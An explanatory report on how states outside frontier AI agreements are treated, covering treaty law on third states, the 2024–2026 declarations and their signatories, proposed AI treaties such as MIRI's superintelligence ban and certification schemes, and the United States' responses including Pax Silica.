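# How states respond to frontier AI agreements written without them

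## What does it mean to be outside a frontier AI agreement?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Since 2024, groups of governments have made a series of agreements on AI, a few of which focus on frontier AI. Nearly all are declarations, which are joint statements that create no legal obligation. Researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further. Each of these texts has outside states, meaning states that have not joined, whether because the drafters did not ask them, because they refused, or because they have not decided.

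Most states' absence from a frontier AI agreement matters little, because few countries can build a frontier model, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The absence of a state that can build one is a bigger problem. Suppose ten states are able to train a model that nobody can reliably control, and nine promise not to. If the tenth goes ahead, the other nine face the danger anyway and have given up the profits and military uses for nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, since the least careful state sets the level of safety for everyone. Copying makes the problem worse because a finished model is a set of computer files that its owner can send abroad. In the Paris Call of November 2026, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently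 global" and beyond what any one state, company or international organisation can manage.

A state outside an agreement can undo it without breaking any rule, because members who fear falling behind that state have a reason to leave. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want to promote responsible use but are afraid of falling behind rivals, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

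A state's absence weakens some rules more than others. A cap on dangerous capabilities works only if every state able to develop them takes part. Shared test methods and incident alerts remain useful without a large power because the participating states still learn from each other, though they learn nothing about accidents in that power's laboratories.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Delegates negotiate the text of a treaty, then adopt it by consensus or by vote. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for other treaties. Its default for international conferences is adoption by two-thirds of the states present and voting.

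The text then opens for signature. A signatory has endorsed the text but usually does not yet have to carry it out. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. A state commits itself to the treaty by ratifying it, which means formally confirming its consent, usually after a vote at home. In the United States that vote takes two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents have signed many treaties that the Senate never approved. A latecomer can accede, which means joining in one step a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. These steps have full effect only once the treaty enters into force and begins to bind its parties, which normally requires a set number of ratifications or ratification by particular states.

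The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how long it can take for a treaty to enter into force after states sign it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and the Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force about three months after five ratifications, including three by Council members, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026. Strictly speaking, a party is a state that has accepted a treaty's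 duties and for which the treaty is in force, so every state is still outside this one.

### The third-state rule

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third state", one that is not a party, unless that state consents. The consent required for an obligation is stricter than for a right. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, the law presumes that the outside state assents to a right until it indicates otherwise, although a state that uses the right has to meet the conditions attached to it. Under Article 37, the parties need the outside state's agreement to change or cancel an obligation it has accepted, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. They also need its agreement to withdraw a right if theyended up intending that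 right to last until the outside state agreed to give it up.

A group of states could offer an outside state access to its safety tests by treaty, and the outsider's silence would count as acceptance. The group would need the outsider's written consent to limit its training runs.

Article 38 leaves open a slower route. A rule in a treaty can harden into customary law, which binds states generally. For that, states have to follow the rule widely and do so because they believe the law requires it. The standard case is a dispute over the North Sea seabed that the International Court of Justice decided in 1969. West Germany had signed but not ratified a convention on the continental shelf. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the convention's method for drawing boundaries had become custom and bound West Germany anyway. The judges disagreed, by eleven votes to six. They accepted that a treaty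 rule can become custom, even quickly, but wanted to see widespread participation that included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For a rule on frontier AI those would have to be the United States and China, which are the likeliest outsiders. A state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can also, on the usual view, escape it. (The United States has itself never ratified the Vienna Convention. It accepts much of the convention as a statement of custom.)

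The UN Security Council offers a faster way to bind states that have not joined a treaty. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103, their Charter duties prevail over their duties under any other treaty. The Council normally uses this power on a particular crisis, but Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, came close to general legislation. It bars every state from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such attempts and to control exports of related materials. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan even though they had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution.

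Resolution 1540 is a narrow precedent. The Security Council aimed it at terrorists and smugglers, not at states' own weapons programmes, and stated that it did not alter any state's rights or duties under the existing weapons treaties. The Council could in principle bind India or the United Arab Emirates to a rule on frontier AI, but it could not bind the United States or China against their will, because any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision.

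The third-state rule covers only legal duties. Parties may still keep an outside state's AI models out of their markets or refuse to sell it chips, as long as they don't break other commitments to that state, such as those in trade agreements.

### Three ways of being outside

Some states are outside an agreement because they were never invited to help draft it. When the Council of Europe drafted its AI convention, only its 46 members could vote. According to Data Phoenix, the other participants were the European Union, the observer states Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States, and six other non-members, Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China did not take part, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts its absence among the reasons to question the treaty's legitimacy. China could ask to join later, but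 a state that took no part in the drafting can accede only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every party agrees.

Other states are invited but refuse to sign, so they cannot complain that they were excluded. The United States and China both sent delegations to the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but neither signed the declaration.

A state can also take part in the negotiations and be outvoted, as the United States was in 1998, when a conference in Rome adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court by 120 votes to 7. The expert group that discusses lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva works by consensus, so a single government can hold up the text. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, point out that frustrated states could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which does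 not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as the states behind the bans on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) did. The choice of forum therefore strongly affects who ends up outside. Consensus keeps every state in but often produces a weak text or none, and the stronger text that voting allows leaves some states outside.

Real cases do not always fit one of these descriptions. The United States had no vote on the Council of Europe convention, yet Hoxtell, drawing on interviews, found that it and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. American officials pressed for high-level principles and for a treaty that covered only the public sector's use of AI. European negotiators accepted a looser text to gain wider membership. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. Of the eleven non-members that helped with the drafting, six (Mexico, the Holy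 See, Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru) have not signed, so helping to draft a treaty does not reliably lead a state to become a party to it.

### What an outside state can do

Governments have roughly seven responses open to them:

- Join: sign and ratify, or accede later, and take on the same duties as the other parties.
- Comply without joining: keep some or all of the rules while accepting no legal duty to do so.
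- Ignore: carry on as before, without campaigning against the agreement.
- Resist openly: attack the agreement in public and press other states to stay out.
- Build a rival agreement: create or promote another text or organisation in its place.
- Attract restricted work: invite companies and researchers to do on its territory what the parties forbid on theirs.
- Retaliate: punish the parties, for example with tariffs or by cutting off supplies they need.

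A state can do several of these at once, or move from one to another as governments change. Complying without joining is the hardest to recognise. A country with no frontier laboratory complies with a cap on frontier training without changing anything it does, so its compliance is no evidence that the cap influenced it. Useful evidence comes from cases where a state gave up something it could have done and had a reason to want.

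### The agreements from 2024 to 2026

Seven texts make up most of the record on AI. Two come from the same series of summits on military AI. Supporters of the "Blueprint for Action", agreed in Seoul in 2024, want humans to keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The 20-point A Coruña declaration covers human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and training. Two more texts come from the general AI summits. The Paris statement of February 2025 is about open, inclusive and sustainable AI, and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is mostly about voluntary schemes to spread access to the technology.

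Only two of the seven deal directly with frontier AI. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. In the Paris Call, governments and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating models and to rapid alerts about incidents. The developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training.

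| Agreement | Date | Drafters | Legal force | Signatories | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened September 2024 | Council of Europe members, with the EU and 11 non-member states | Treaty, not yet in force | 20 states and the EU, including the US, UK, Canada and Japan | China, India, Australia |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action (military AI) | September 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts | Declaration | About 60 states, including the US | China |
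| Paris AI summit statement | February 2025 | France and India as co-chairs | Declaration | About 60 states and organisations, including China and India | US, UK |
| A Coruña declaration (military AI) | February 2026 | Spain and summit partners | Declaration | 35 of 85 states attending | US, China |
| New Delhi AI summit declaration | February 2026 | India | Declaration | More than 80 states, including the US and China | Neither leading AI power |
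| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Finland and Norway | Declaration | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | France as host | Declaration | 9 governments by 10 November, and AI companies | US, China, Germany, India |

The United States and China have each signed some of these texts and refused others. Both have signed only the New Delhi declaration, which asks almost nothing of anyone, and both have stayed out of the two texts that concern frontier AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the Paris Call discussions, as the journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), and Google and Meta were not among the companies that signed.

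Membership elsewhere is more fluid. The day after the Finnish and Norwegian launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Britain, France and Japan among the missing AI powers. Seven weeks later all three had endorsed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, and the Dutch version of the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version does not. Both frontier texts were open to further endorsements when their sponsors published them.

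As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI. The Council of Europe convention will not do so even when it enters into force, because it exempts national security and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which build the frontier models. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors in full. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". The nearest thing to a plan for a stronger regime is the last request in the Finnish and Norwegian call, where the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

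## What would proposed AI treaties do to states outside them?

Researchers have proposed what an international institution should do about a state that stays outside it, which the Finnish and Norwegian leaders did not. Under these proposals, such a state might lose export customers or its supply of chips, and at the extreme it might lose its data centres to a military strike. No government has adopted any of the proposals as policy.

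### A ban led by the United States and China

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, published the draft treaty with the harshest terms for outsiders, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore designed the treaty to reach states that never sign it.

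The treaty mainly limits training, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The ceiling is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Parties would also stop research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to roughly a third each year. They would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities.

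States outside the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would not be bound by it, so it restricts what parties can sell them. Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for requests to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them. Parties would also need authorisation to sell them ordinary chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, including the processors in phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in a party's data centre or use its models online, though Scher and colleagues note that the parties could later end both kinds of access.

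The plan depends on how few companies make AI chips. In a post on non-party states, MIRI's governance team points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three Korean and American companies dominate memory production. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would lose value even if nobody interfered with it. The plan assumes that China joins the coalition. China already has a domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips, and a coalition without it would be trying to deny chips to the one outsider with a serious chance of making its own.

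If denial fails, the parties can escalate from diplomacy to trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII then authorises "Protective Actions" against parties and non-parties alike, which are sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A state taking such action needs credible evidence, must keep the action necessary and proportionate, and must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the action to change a regime. In an emergency, it may skip the milder steps. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

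An outside state could damage the coalition even if it never came close to building superintelligence. A member could secretly move forbidden research to a laboratory in the outside state, and MIRI's team worries that such collaboration would destroy trust among the members. The team also worries about researchers emigrating. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work, so even a few departures could matter. Companies outside the agreement could undercut firms that bear the costs of compliance, and those firms would then lobby their own governments to stay out. Monitoring outsiders would cost the most at the beginning, when there are many of them and few members to share the expense.

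The draft's restrictions would apply to people even when they cross borders. Parties may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help with it in other ways. MIRI's team adds that researchers who move abroad to do such work should risk arrest, and that the coalition should pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. Specialists are easier to track because there are few of them, but tracking them does little about knowledge that someone has already taken abroad.

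Taiwan needs its own arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic position makes signing difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it comply without joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

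### Audits and pauses

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let frontier development continue under supervision. The treaty would set a threshold of training computation above which developers face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

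An order of that kind applies only to developers in states that have consented to it, so the weakest-link problem remains. Its severity depends on the compute threshold, which ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their own limits, 16 H100s could perform 10²¹ operations in under a day but would need about 20 years for 10²⁵. Almost any country could therefore contain a developer who breaks the rule if the threshold is at the bottom of the range, while only states with large data centres matter if it is at the top.

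### Certification and trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that relies on access to markets. An International AI Organization would inspect countries rather than companies, and certify those whose laws and regulators meet a minimum standard. One version of the standard would require licences for models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP instead of licensing it.

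Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the organisation that certifies states would have no power to punish anybody. Certified states would instead pass laws banning imports of any product with AI from an uncertified country in its supply chain. A carmaker that used an uncertified country's model to design its brakes, for example, could not sell the car in a certified market. Certified states could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified ones. The idea comes from aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls below international standards.

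Punishing an outsider also hurts the country that does it, and each government would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that keeps buying from uncertified suppliers risks losing its own certificate. This condition would make the scheme hard to start, because the first members would need more political will, and fragile if a large market left. They concede that a key state's exit could set off a cascade. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could run a military project outside it.

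On the forum LessWrong, eva b describes a plan in which middle powers form a coalition without the superpowers and treat them as outsiders. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and imports of AI services, then escalate to targeted sanctions and broad embargoes as outsiders did more dangerous research. The companies that MIRI's team lists would give the coalition some leverage, since the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan hold several bottlenecks in the chip supply. But the United States could pressure the members one at a time, and each would have to decide whether the others would share its losses.

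### What joining would bring

A state that joins the MIRI treaty mainly gains permission to keep its AI chips under supervision, buy more of them, and go on running existing models. MIRI's team would also offer access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and technical and financial help for poorer countries, but it gives no figures for any of these. The members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the organisation's regular budget. Under Article XIII, a member would get access to a model it did not train only if the owner agreed.

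The gap in Article VI weakens these offers. If an outsider can rent the same chips and use the same models over the internet, the promise of access gives it little reason to join. If the parties block that use to make membership worth more, they also take away safe uses of AI, such as medical ones, from people whose government refused to sign.

The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, or a separate one, would share safe AI technology and spread its benefits. It would also monitor companies for any state that asked, so a small country could qualify for certification without building an expensive regulator of its own. The country would still have to impose the penalties itself.

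Other researchers have proposed a joint laboratory, and Scholefield and colleagues review several versions. Miotti and Wasil would reserve all training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a "Multinational AGI Consortium". Bilge would have a joint safety laboratory take over training at 10²³ FLOP and would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state with no frontier company would gain from a share in such a laboratory, but a state with a frontier company would be handing over its most valuable work.

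### Membership and leaving

Most of these proposals concern how to get states to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how states would leave, and makes the timing depend on the state outside the agreement. The paper assumes that the NATO members and China have accepted a cap on training computation, while some states with much less but still significant AI capability have not. Finke expects the signatories to press the others to sign and thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably do so eventually, but plans for the case where some do not.

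In Finke's scenario, an outside state that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke therefore recommends that a party be able to withdraw on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events, so that it can stay ahead. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

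The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke also considers making a joint global AI project one of the conditions, but warns that if the cap could not rise until a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the cap in place by refusing.

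Scher and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of leaving. A party would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. It would then be an outsider, subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure would start a race, whereas Finke fears that states will refuse to join or will cheat if they cannot leave quickly. The difference follows from what each assumes about the parties' ability to keep chips from outsiders. Nobody needs a fast exit if that ability is reliable, but otherwise a 12-month wait and the loss of its chips would leave a cautious state well behind a reckless one.

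| Proposal | Who drafts | Who may join | What outsiders lose | What joiners gain | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China lead | Any state, with near-universal membership as the aim | AI chips, chipmaking machines and, in the last resort, safety from attack | Supervised use of chips, and help with costs | Parties, under a US–China council |
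| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | States with AI safety institutes are the likely core | States that accept audits and pauses | Influence over which models the network pauses | Audited models and a say in oversight | Network of safety institutes |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | A small group may start, with wider input | Any state that meets the standard | Export markets for AI products, and chip imports | Market access, monitoring help and shared technology | Certified states, through trade law |
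| Cap with an exit (Finke) | NATO members and China, by assumption | Other states, under pressure from members | Good relations with the members | A shared limit that they can leave in four months | Mostly reputation, with possible sanctions |

### One state under two schemes

A mid-sized country might have a single data centre of 20,000 H100s, bought before any treaty, and no factory that can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, this data centre would need about 14 hours.

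If the country stayed out of the MIRI treaty, foreign intelligence services would probably know about the building, since Scher and colleagues think such services can find data centres half that size. The country could not replace its chips as they failed. If it trained a model for more than those 14 hours, the run would count as an attempt to build superintelligence under the draft's definitions, and the parties could escalate towards sabotage or a strike. Its position is less clear if it only runs existing models for its hospitals. Article I reserves such chips for parties, but Protective Actions must respond to activities aimed at superintelligence, so the parties would have good grounds for sanctions but not for bombing.

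If the country joins, it keeps the data centre but must declare the chips within 120 days. After that, it must accept continuous inspection and give up large training runs, though it may buy replacement chips. The terms can also change without its vote, because amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees on them. If the country left, it would lose the 20,000 chips.

Under certification, the same country could train whatever it liked while staying outside, and nobody would threaten its data centre. How much it lost would depend on who used the data centre. If foreign companies rented most of the computing power to build products for certified markets, they would leave, and the data centre might never pay for itself. If the main user were the country's own defence ministry, the import bans would do almost no harm, and only the shortage of new chips would hurt. If the country joined,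 it could continue large training runs but would have to license them, and it might have to stop trading in AI with uncertified neighbours. It could later leave and keep its chips, but it would lose access to certified markets.

Certification puts the most pressure on states that sell AI abroad and very little on states that want it for security. The MIRI treaty puts pressure on both, but if an outsider refuses to give way, the harm to everyone is far greater than under certification.

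### Whether coercing outsiders is legitimate

A country that never accepted a limit on training can fairly ask why others may attack it for exceeding that limit. Under the third-state rule, a treaty does not bind a country that has not consented to it. Two governments would write the limit, amend it and judge whether the country had exceeded it, and both would keep the models they had already trained.

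Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger every state, so stopping it is self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that states may have to act first because the danger could develop quickly. They also think states would use force anyway once they understood the threat. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without a treaty clause directing them to. Writing the power to use force into a treaty makes the deterrent clearer and lets the drafters limit that power. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict, because it gives frightened governments verification and dispute procedures to try before using force.

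This reply is stronger on practical grounds than on legal ones. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read it to include an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is very different from an attack in the usual sense. The parties can promise not to punish one another for a strike, but they cannot waive the rights of the country they hit. The promised review is also weak. The Executive Council would examine each Protective Action, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The self-defence argument also persuades only those who accept the estimate of the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is remote, or safe, will see two leading powers stopping the race while they are ahead.

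Trager and colleagues' proposal is easier to defend, because certified states would be withholding their own trade, subject to trade law. Still, they write that all countries have a stake in AI governance but not all have "meaningful representation", and they expect less advanced states to be wary of rules made without them. They propose a governing board with seats for frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society. They would give the most advanced countries extra influence because those countries might otherwise stay away, though this would make the arrangement somewhat less fair. They warn that inspecting companies abroad as a condition of trade would be controversial. They also advise governments to consider starting with a small group and adding members later, but those later members would find many of the standards already written.

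## How has the United States responded to AI agreements led by others?

President Biden's administration signed AI texts led by other governments. Since President Trump took office in January 2025, his administration has signed only one of the major texts, the New Delhi declaration. It has put its own effort into Pax Silica, a group of governments concerned with the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI.

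### From signing to refusing

In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and endorsed the Seoul blueprint on military AI. Neither step committed the United States to much, since American negotiators had helped to loosen the convention and the blueprint was only a declaration. The United States has not ratified the convention, though the Trump administration does not seem to have renounced the signature.

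In February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, the United States refused to sign a statement that France and India had put to governments at the Paris AI summit. Britain also refused, while China signed. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed.

Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons for not signing in a speech quoted in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that AI had to stay free of ideological bias. He complained about the cost of EU privacy and content rules for small companies, and warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, apparently meaning China. Little of this concerned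 the Paris statement, which imposed no regulations. Its signatories agreed to launch a public-interest AI platform and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. CSIS mentions reports that the United States also objected to the text itself, over its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Britain did not sign either, for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that a government opposes AI rules unless it also explains why it refused.

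The United States attended the military AI summit in A Coruña in February 2026 but did not sign the text, and no explanation is available. The subject alone is unlikely to be the reason, because the United States launched its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, under Biden. The change of administration probably mattered more than anything in the text.

### The United Nations panel

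In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research and publish an annual report, but they cannot make rules. The United States seems to have let the resolution creating both pass without a vote, although it was willing to stand alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records it as the only state to vote against an unrelated text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States.

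The United States took a harder position a month later. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that concern about existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The Lexington Institute's sympathetic *Kratsios On AI* presents the speech as notice that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

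On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. The United States had requested the recorded vote and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United Nations lists Paraguay as the only other state to vote against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, so no American ally in Europe or Asia voted with the United States.

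Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi. In his speech there, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He accused the UN dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and told governments not to join international efforts that were purely symbolic or that sacrificed their self-determination. The United States then signed the summit's declaration along with China, Russia, Iran and more than 80 other countries. The American government technology outlet MeriTalk points out that the text favours voluntary measures led by industry, which was already the administration's policy.

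### From the General Assembly to the Paris Call

On 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN General Assembly that countries should create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Speaking later that day, Trump dismissed international efforts to control AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said that he expected AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and did not want to stifle it, and that the government would watch it through the Department of Justice. He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

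Kratsios argued at the Security Council the next day that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. He instead announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

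The American response to the Paris Call in November was less clear-cut. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions in Paris, but the United States did not sign. If it had objected to the whole exercise, it could have sent nobody. Bessent's presence may mean that some officials saw value in the alerts and common evaluations promised in the text, or only that they wanted to influence what their allies agreed to.

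At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop the framework within a year and give it independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He repeated the request at the Security Council the next day and also asked for common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). No American reply to the November request is known. Trump's September speech comes closest, because he gave it a few hours after Guterres had proposed the same framework, though without the deadline.

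### Pax Silica

American officials have offered other countries access to American technology and a place in a supply network called Pax Silica. Seven governments signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, agreeing to work together on secure supply chains. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists them as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank.

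At the group's second summit, in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a separate text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its first priority is "pro-innovation regulation", meaning policies that advance technology and promote investment. Helberg said governments should focus more on AI's opportunities than on restricting it. He also criticised countries that try to build every layer of the technology at home, and proposed "innovation sovereignty", in which each country specialises and trades with partners it trusts. According to the Italian outlet Startmag, Helberg thinks the digital sovereignty discussed at the UN could lead to "synchronized mediocrity".

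In IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau states the purpose more bluntly, calling for an end to "the myth of AI global governance" in the UN and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes. More than 20 countries supported the AI Opportunity text at that point, and ITIF counted 35 by August.

The third text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The State Department's press release, reproduced in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists nine partners besides the United States: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) follows the *Financial Times* in counting eight. The *Financial Times*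 list, repeated in InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), leaves out Singapore. The official count is better supported for the day of signing. A State Department photograph caption printed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) includes Singapore, and the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily also counts nine partners in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), which attacks the group as an exclusive circle. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within about a week.

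The ten governments agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications. They promised to strengthen enforcement of their national rules for protecting both, and proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to the State Department's account, these promises are meant to keep AI technology away from rivals. They do not limit what a member's own laboratories may train.

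The administration also has an export programme for countries that want AI but cannot build all of it. Kratsios announced several additions to it in New Delhi, including finance from American development agencies, a scheme to fit local companies' products into the American system, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers within the Peace Corps. This is a kind of benefit sharing, but recipients get the benefits by adopting American technology and do not have to accept a safety rule.

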